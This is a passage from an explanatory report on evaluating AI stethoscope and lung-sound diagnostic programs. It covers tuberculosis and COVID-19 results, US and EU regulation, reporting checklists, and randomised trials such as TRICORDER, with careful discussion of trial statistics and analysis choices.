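| Peru | 5 of 8 | 13 of 22 | 61% |

In Uganda, the program flagged nearly everyone with tuberculosis but also most people without it. The averages are similar in all four countries, so the main difference may be that scores were generally higher in Uganda. A local threshold could correct this, but it would not make the program better at separating the two groups. Testing in a new country can't fully explain the results, because sensitivity was only 73% in South Africa, where the training data came from, though that figure is very uncertain with only 26 patients.

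Neither study reached the World Health Organization's minimum of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Cox and colleagues still see potential in a test that takes five minutes, works offline and costs an estimated 67 US cents. They cite modelling in which a test with a sensitivity of only 70% finds more cases overall because it reaches more people. They also expect fewer false alarms in the general population, where fewer people have other lung diseases. This is plausible, but people without symptoms may have milder tuberculosis that is harder to hear.

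Their suggestion that the stethoscope might improve on asking about symptoms is less convincing, because its specificity was 50%, compared with the 65% to 95% they give for symptom screening. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* describes this use of stethoscopes as early research with "no established role in screening or diagnosis".

### What the law requires in late 2026

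In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually regulates programs that diagnose disease as medical devices. Most devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo procedure, and high-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the strongest evidence. The FDA can ask for a clinical study under any of these procedures, but no general rule requires every AI device to pass a confirmatory test on new patients.

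FDA clearance applies to a particular product and use. ResApp's sleep apnoea app received 510(k) clearance in July 2022, about two weeks after the company's COVID-19 test failed. Anyone who read only that ResApp had an FDA-cleared diagnostic app could easily have thought the clearance covered the COVID-19 test.

Manufacturers also want to keep improving AI devices once they are on the market. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes in advance which changes it will make and how it will test them. If the FDA agrees to the plan, those changes do not need a new application. For a lung-sound program, a plan might allow retraining on recordings from a new stethoscope if sensitivity in a separate group of patients stays above a fixed minimum. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance is not legally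 binding.

Broader FDA guidance, which an agency agenda lists as still to be finalised, would cover an AI device from development to everyday use. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA expects manufacturers to test their devices on representative groups of patients, look for bias and monitor performance after launch. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is one of the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In August 2026, the agency also asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI, and it has published a discussion paper on the subject (FDA, 2026).

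Programs that hospitals build for their own use do not fit this system well. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for programs from academic medical centres, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks the government should neither treat them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer collects evidence that the device is safe and works as intended. Software that informs a diagnosis generally belongs in class IIa or higher, so an independent certification organisation, called a notified body, must check the evidence before the manufacturer can add the CE mark. Manufacturers of most class I devices check their own compliance. ResApp sold its cough counter in Europe as a class I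 device, but a program that diagnoses pneumonia would need outside review. The notified body can accept existing data, so a CE mark does not prove that anyone ran a confirmatory test.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. Manufacturers will have to manage the quality of their training data, keep records and enable human oversight. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest.

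The World Health Organization (WHO) cannot authorise devices, but many countries follow its recommendations. Its 2023 guidance on regulating AI for health recommends testing tools on independent data and requiring stronger clinical evidence for riskier ones. For tuberculosis screening, the WHO has endorsed AI that reads chest X-rays, but not AI that analyses coughs or stethoscope recordings, as Barrett and colleagues note.

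### How much evidence authorised devices have

By early 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,350 AI devices, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI/ML SaMD Guidance*. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues reported on 521 of these devices in *Nature Medicine* in 2024. They found prospective validation for 148 (28%), a randomised trial for only 22, and no published clinical validation for 226 (43%). Some manufacturers may have given the FDA unpublished data, but doctors deciding whether to use a device cannot examine it.

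Lee and colleagues (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) linked 60 of 950 authorised AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which happened within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation tended to have more recalls. This does not prove that better testing would have prevented the recalls, because devices also differ in how widely hospitals use them and how closely anyone checks them for faults. A recall can also be a simple software correction. Still, a silent trial might have found the kind of problems that appear within a year.

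### Checklists for researchers and reviewers

Several checklists help researchers to describe a study of medical AI completely, and help readers to judge it.

| Checklist | Type of study | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI (2025) | Diagnostic accuracy of an AI test | Sources and division of the data, version of the algorithm, threshold, reference standard |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Development or testing of a prediction model | Sample size, missing data, calibration, fairness, access to the code |
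| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Prediction models that a reviewer wants to appraise | Quality and risk of bias in the choice of patients, predictors, outcomes and analysis |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | First use of an AI system in live care | How clinicians use it, errors, safety, changes to the system |

Unlike the others, which guide how a study is reported, PROBAST+AI is for judging the study itself. A paper can follow STARD-AI perfectly and still describe a poor study. For example, it might state clearly that every infected participant was on a ward, which a reviewer using PROBAST+AI would rate as a high risk of bias.

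The checklists also suit different stages. STARD-AI would apply to the Geneva team's diagnostic arm, and TRIPOD+AI would apply to a model that predicts who will become severely ill. DECIDE-AI would apply once nurses or doctors began to see the results. For that stage, *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of AI for brain scans, recommends comparing clinicians' work with and without the program, including how often their decisions change and how much time they need.

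Glangetas and colleagues attached a different checklist, STROBE, to the Geneva protocol. It covers observational studies of all kinds, so it has items on how researchers recruited participants and dealt with bias, but none on dividing recordings between training and test sets or on fixing an algorithm. The four checklists in the table did not exist in March 2021, but the original STARD and TRIPOD did. STARD's 2015 version requires authors to report whether they chose the threshold in advance, so using it might have alerted the team to one of the gaps in its plan.

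### Should the rules be lighter in an epidemic?

Delay can cause harm in an epidemic, because when swabs are scarce and laboratories are slow, even a mediocre program that anyone can run on a phone might prevent infections. In a declared emergency, US law lets the FDA authorise a device if it is reasonable to believe that it may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks, which is a much lower standard than usual.

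ResApp's figures partly support this argument. Suppose a town has 1,000 people to test, 50 of them infected, but only 441 swabs. Swabbing people at random would reach about 22 of the infected people, while swabbing everyone the cough test flagged would reach 42, even at the disappointing accuracy found in the validation study. The program would clearly be better than choosing at random, though a short questionnaire might do as well.

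The same example also shows why the program needs an independent test. Whether it does more good than harm depends on its accuracy, which the pilot badly overestimated. Using the pilot's figures, the town would expect to need 236 swabs and miss four infected people, but it would actually need almost twice as many swabs and miss eight. If the town used the program instead of swabs to decide who should isolate, about nine in ten of the people told to isolate would be uninfected.

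Experience with COVID-19 antibody tests supports this caution. In March 2020, the FDA let companies sell these tests without its authorisation, provided the companies had validated the tests themselves. It tightened the policy in May, after inaccurate tests had reached the market.

A confirmatory test also takes the least time during an epidemic, because so many people are infected. At the infection rate of November 2020, the Geneva team could have recruited about 2,160 visitors in under a week, enough to include the 246 infected people needed for a precise estimate of sensitivity. Cox and colleagues found that a recording with their stethoscope took five minutes, so recording all the visitors would take 180 hours, or a week's work for five people.

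Veeva's *Testing the accuracy of a digital test to diagnose covid19* lists a study, planned by researchers in Britain, of programs connected with the ZOE health app. It was to have an estimated million participants and run in phases of just 14 days. Before each phase, the team would freeze a set of models and submit them for testing on data that had not yet been collected. Developers could keep improving their models while they waited for a result and enter the new versions in the next phase.

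A regulator could combine this with a temporary authorisation. It would allow the program to help decide who gets a scarce swab, but not to replace the swab. The authorisation would end after a few weeks unless a locked version of the program had passed a test on new patients. If a manufacturer could not recruit enough infected people in that time, the epidemic would probably be subsiding, which would be a good reason to ask for an extension.

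## Randomised trials of AI stethoscopes

A program can pass a confirmatory accuracy test and still make no difference to patients. Suppose that 100 patients at a group of clinics have undiagnosed heart failure. Doctors use an AI stethoscope on 30 of them, the program flags 24 (a sensitivity of 80%), and the doctors send 18 of those for a scan. If 12 of the 18 would have been diagnosed that year anyway, the device has added only six diagnoses. Those six patients benefit only if the earlier diagnosis leads to treatment that helps them.

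Better information does not always change what doctors do. The University of Oxford (2026) reported that rapid tests for respiratory infections are unlikely to reduce antibiotic prescribing on their own, based on PRUDENCE, a trial with 2,639 patients in 13 European countries. In another trial, reported in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, a generative AI assistant improved the quality of clinicians' decisions, but short-term patient outcomes did not change significantly.

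To measure a device's effect, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. Clinics that choose to buy an AI stethoscope may have keener doctors or better access to scans than other clinics. Randomly assigning the device to clinics or patients tends to even out such differences between the groups, including those that nobody has measured.

The largest trials of AI stethoscopes are about the heart, so they apply to lung sounds only by analogy. They can show whether doctors use such a device and act on its results, but not whether a program can recognise pneumonia or COVID-19.

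### TRICORDER: 205 general practices

*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which took place in 205 British general practices. The researchers randomly chose 96 practices, with 701,933 registered patients, to receive AI stethoscopes and training. The other 109, with 851,242 patients, gave usual care. The device records 15 seconds of heart sounds and an electrocardiogram (ECG), the heart's electrical signal. Three programs then check for a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes) and valve disease.

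Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) had published the protocol under the same title. Doctors could decide when to use the device, and the main outcome was the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in patients' records. The researchers also hoped that more patients would be diagnosed in general practice, since 70% to 80% are diagnosed only after an emergency hospital admission.

AI stethoscopes did not significantly increase heart failure diagnoses. The rate of new diagnoses in practices that had them was 0.94 times the rate in the other practices (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), which makes a rise of more than about 2% unlikely. The trial was designed to detect a rise from 0.62 to 0.79 diagnoses per 1,000 patients a year, which is 27% (given as 22% in the protocol). Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that detection of atrial fibrillation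 and valve disease did not increase significantly either.

The researchers mainly blame low use. The practices recorded 12,725 examinations, equal to 1.8% of their registered patients and about 13 for each clinician who used the device. After 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026). Kelshiker said the device added steps to appointments and did not work well with electronic health records.

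Low use is a plausible explanation, although the protocol had assumed only about 60 examinations per practice a year and the actual average was 133. A few practices may have done most of the examinations. The program may also have missed many cases. In a comment on StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), Florian Klinglmueller writes that the paper reports a sensitivity of only 20% to 40% for the device and a specificity above 90%. He could not find how the researchers established who had the disease. In an earlier British study cited by Barrett and colleagues, the sensitivity for signs of heart failure was 82.7% and the specificity 79.9%.

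Galvin (2025) reported in *AI stethoscope can detect heart conditions in just 15 seconds* that about two-thirds of the patients flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it after a blood test or scan. The researchers acknowledged that these false alarms could cause anxiety and unnecessary tests, and recommended the device only for patients with suspected heart problems, not for routine check-ups.

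### Comparing only the patients whom doctors examined

The result of 0.94 comes from an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone in their randomly assigned groups, whether or not a doctor used the device on them. Kelshiker and colleagues also did what they call a "per-protocol" analysis, which compared patients examined with the AI stethoscope to similar patients from the control practices.

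| | Rate of new diagnoses, examined patients against matched controls | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 2.33 | 1.28 to 4.26 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 3.45 | 2.24 to 5.32 |
| Valve disease | 1.92 | 1.09 to 3.40 |

These results may exaggerate the device's effect, because doctors chose whom to examine and had good reason to choose patients who seemed to have heart trouble. In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 patients see their doctors, who suspect heart trouble in 100 patients in each group. Within a year, 10 of those 100 are diagnosed with heart failure in each group, as are 9 of the other 900. Doctors in one group use an AI stethoscope on the 100 suspected patients, but it has no effect. The diagnosis rate is 10% among examined patients and 1.9% in the whole control group, so the useless device appears to increase detection fivefold. An intention-to-treat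 analysis compares the whole groups and correctly finds 19 diagnoses in each.

Matching patients on age and medical history removes some of this bias, but the records may not show why a doctor decided to listen to someone's heart. In the StatsChat post, the statistician Thomas Lumley points out that the controls had seen a doctor in person at least once, but not necessarily for a heart examination. He adds that the comparison leaves out about half of the examined patients because the researchers could not link their records.

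The two analyses are also hard to reconcile. Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, reports 1,342 new cases of heart failure in the practices with AI stethoscopes, which is about 1.9 per 1,000 registered patients. The examined patients might have had five times that rate without the device, because many were old or breathless. If so, and if the device multiplied their diagnoses by 2.33, it would have added about 160 cases and raised the practices' total by about 14%. The intention-to-treat result makes a rise of that size very unlikely. The device may have helped some patients, but much of the apparent benefit probably comes from the choice of whom to examine.

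A health service deciding whether to hand out the stethoscopes needs the intention-to-treat result, because it includes the practices that lost interest. That result does not show what would happen if doctors used the device on every patient with suspected heart failure, and the as-used analysis cannot estimate this reliably. It would be better to record all such patients and randomise which patients' doctors see the result.

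Many news reports gave only the as-used figures, which the researchers had presented at a conference. In August 2025, *AI stethoscope would help doctors pick up heart conditions within seconds* (Newton, 2025) quoted experts calling the device a "real game-changer" and reported plans to introduce it in more practices. Galvin mentioned the false alarms and falling use, but not the intention-to-treat result. As Lumley notes, the trial had already finished by then, and the conference talk and the main result in *The Lancet* differ only in the choice of analysis.

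The confusion continued after the full paper came out. Medcalf's article for Imperial College London has an optimistic headline but clearly states that diagnoses did not increase overall. Eko Health, the manufacturer, opens its announcement, *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026), with the increases among examined patients. In July 2026, Hardner (2026) still presented those increases as the trial's results in a trade magazine article.

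### The Nigerian trial

The same model of stethoscope did better in Nigeria. *Artificial intelligence guided screening for cardiomyopathies in an obstetric population* (Adedinsewo, Morales-Lara and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of screening for cardiomyopathy, a heart muscle disease that weakens the heart's pumping. The disease is easy to miss during pregnancy, which can cause similar symptoms. The trial randomly assigned 1,232 women who were pregnant or had given birth in the past year to AI screening or usual care.

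Among women who completed the first visit, the researchers counted a weak heart as detected in 24 of 587 in the AI group (4.1%) and 12 of 608 in the control group (2.0%). The odds ratio was 2.12 (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 4.27). This evidence is encouraging but not very strong, because the difference would not have been statistically significant with two fewer cases in the AI group.

| | TRICORDER | Nigerian trial |
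|---|---|---|
| Who could be tested | Adults registered at general practices | Pregnant women and new mothers at six hospitals |
| Who decided to use the device | Each doctor | The study protocol |
| Share of the AI group examined | At most 1.8% | Everyone who completed the first visit |
| What followed an alarm | The doctor decided whether to refer the patient | A heart scan, which every woman in the AI group had anyway |
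| What counted as a case | Any new heart failure diagnosis in the records | A weak heart on a scan and, in the AI group, a positive AI result |

Study staff in Nigeria recorded every woman at the first visit, so low use could not hide a benefit. Only 61% of the women came to a second visit, but by then the researchers had found 22 of the 24 cases in the AI group.

The scans also made a large difference. Women in the control group had a scan only if their doctor ordered it, and some may have been unable to pay. If weak hearts were equally common in both groups, about 24 women in the control group had a weak heart at the start, and doctors found only 11 of them through usual care. In Britain, by contrast, an alarm only started a referral process that 10% of patients complete on time, according to the TRICORDER protocol.

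Adedinsewo and colleagues counted a case in the AI group only if the program had flagged the woman, so that the additional scans would not inflate the result. But this rule does not penalise false alarms. A program that flagged every woman would have been credited with all 23 cases present at the first visit, one more than the real program was. The trial therefore shows the benefit of an alarm followed by a guaranteed scan, and some of that benefit comes from the scan.

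The program flagged 122 of the 580 women with usable recordings, including 22 of the 23 with weak hearts. By scanning only the women it flags, a hospital could find nearly all the cases with about a fifth of the scans, which is valuable in a country with roughly 450 cardiologists for more than 200 million people.

The trial does not show that screening improved the women's health. Twelve women died in the AI group and three in the control group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (hazard ratio 4.20, interval 1.18 to 14.87). Heart disease caused five of the deaths in the AI group and all three in the control group. Adedinsewo and colleagues suggest that they may have missed deaths among the controls, because Nigeria has no national death register and staff had less contact with those families. This is plausible, since they learned of nine of the 15 deaths by phone, but unproven. A trial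 testing whether screening saves lives would have to follow both groups equally closely.

AI can also help doctors detect more cases of a weak heart in ordinary primary care. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes a trial in which a program analysed ECGs, with 120 primary care teams and 22,641 patients. Doctors diagnosed a weak heart in 2.1% of patients in the AI group and 1.6% in the control group. The result may have been better than in TRICORDER because the program worked with standard ECGs, so doctors did not have to get used to a new device.

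### Trials of programs that analyse lung sounds

Searches found only one completed randomised trial of automatic lung-sound analysis. *Clinical efficacy and satisfaction of a digital wheeze detector* (Do, van Aalderen and colleagues, 2024) studied 167 young children with recurrent wheezing in Berlin, Istanbul and London. The parents of 87 children received WheezeScan, a device held against the child's chest for about 30 seconds. In an earlier comparison with specialists, the device had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95.7%.

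After 90 days, the average score on a questionnaire about wheezing had improved in both groups, from 64.5 to 79.1 in the WheezeScan group and from 66.3 to 76.2 in the control group. The adjusted difference was 3.6 points (interval −2.3 to 9.4), so there may have been a moderate benefit or none. Without a control group, the device would have looked like a success, and 60% of the parents who answered thought their child had benefited. The device also made little difference to how often the children used medicine to relieve wheezing. Parents may have known more about their children's breathing but not treated it differently.

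No randomised trial of AI lung auscultation for childhood pneumonia seems to have reported results by December 2026, and none seems to have tested it for COVID-19. Johns Hopkins University is running one pneumonia trial in Bangladesh, *Trial of an AI-enabled Digital Stethoscope to Improve Antibiotic Stewardship (BLAAAST)*, and plans to enrol 2,500 children under five who have non-severe pneumonia according to standard guidelines. Those guidelines recommend antibiotics for all of them, although viruses cause most such illnesses.

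The design avoids TRICORDER's main problem. Staff record every child's lungs, and only then does chance decide whether the AI result affects treatment.

| AI result, hidden from staff and parents | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal lung sounds | Antibiotic | Antibiotic |
| Normal lung sounds | Placebo | Antibiotic |

The researchers expect treatment to fail in about 4% of children within a week, and want to show that the failure rate in the AI group is no more than two percentage points higher. With 1,250 children in each group, a two-point difference would mean 25 additional failures. They also expect the program to reduce antibiotic use by 50% to 60%, which would avoid roughly 690 courses. If failures rose by the full two points, there would be one additional failure for about every 27 courses avoided. Whether that is acceptable is partly a value judgement.

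A successful trial would show that children whom the program clears can usually do without antibiotics, but not that the program is good at choosing them, because children with abnormal sounds get antibiotics in both groups. If almost none of the 2,500 children needed antibiotics, a program that classified them at random would also pass. The trial also can't show whether doctors would follow the program's advice, because the protocol determines the treatment. Johns Hopkins University started the trial on 2 June 2026, and Syfrah (2026), a website that lists clinical trials, gives June 2029 as the expected completion date.

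A South African study of childhood pneumonia, LalelaLung, was due to start on 7 December 2026, according to DataLookout's *The LalelaLung Study*. It will test whether an AI stethoscope makes diagnosis more accurate. Staff and parents will not see the AI results, as Syfrah explains, so the study cannot show whether using those results helps the children.

### What monitoring after launch can detect

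A trial tests particular versions of a program and a stethoscope for a limited time. Clinics may later buy different stethoscopes, which can make the program less accurate. If a health service logs the stethoscope model used for each recording, it can compare how often the program raises an alarm with each one. A large difference between similar groups of patients would be a reason to investigate.

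Monitoring can also reveal rare harms. If a false all-clear seriously delayed treatment for one patient in 1,000, a trial with 587 people in the AI group would have a 56% chance of including no such case. Among 100,000 patients, there would be about 100. But monitoring usually has no control group. Without the three deaths among the Nigerian controls, the twelve in the AI group might not have seemed unusual.

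Doctors may also start using a device on people it was not intended for. In TRICORDER, about a third of the patients flagged for heart failure had it. If doctors used the stethoscope at routine check-ups, where heart failure might be a fifth as common, only about one in eleven flagged patients would have the condition. A health service would see a larger share of follow-up tests come back normal.

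The TRICORDER protocol included reports to practices every six months on how many patients the device had flagged and what share of them doctors had referred. A health service could continue these reports after launch and would quickly see if practices stopped using the device or ignored its alarms. It could also search hospital records for people admitted with heart failure soon after the device had cleared them. To find most of these patients, it would have to link recordings to patients' records more reliably than the trial did.
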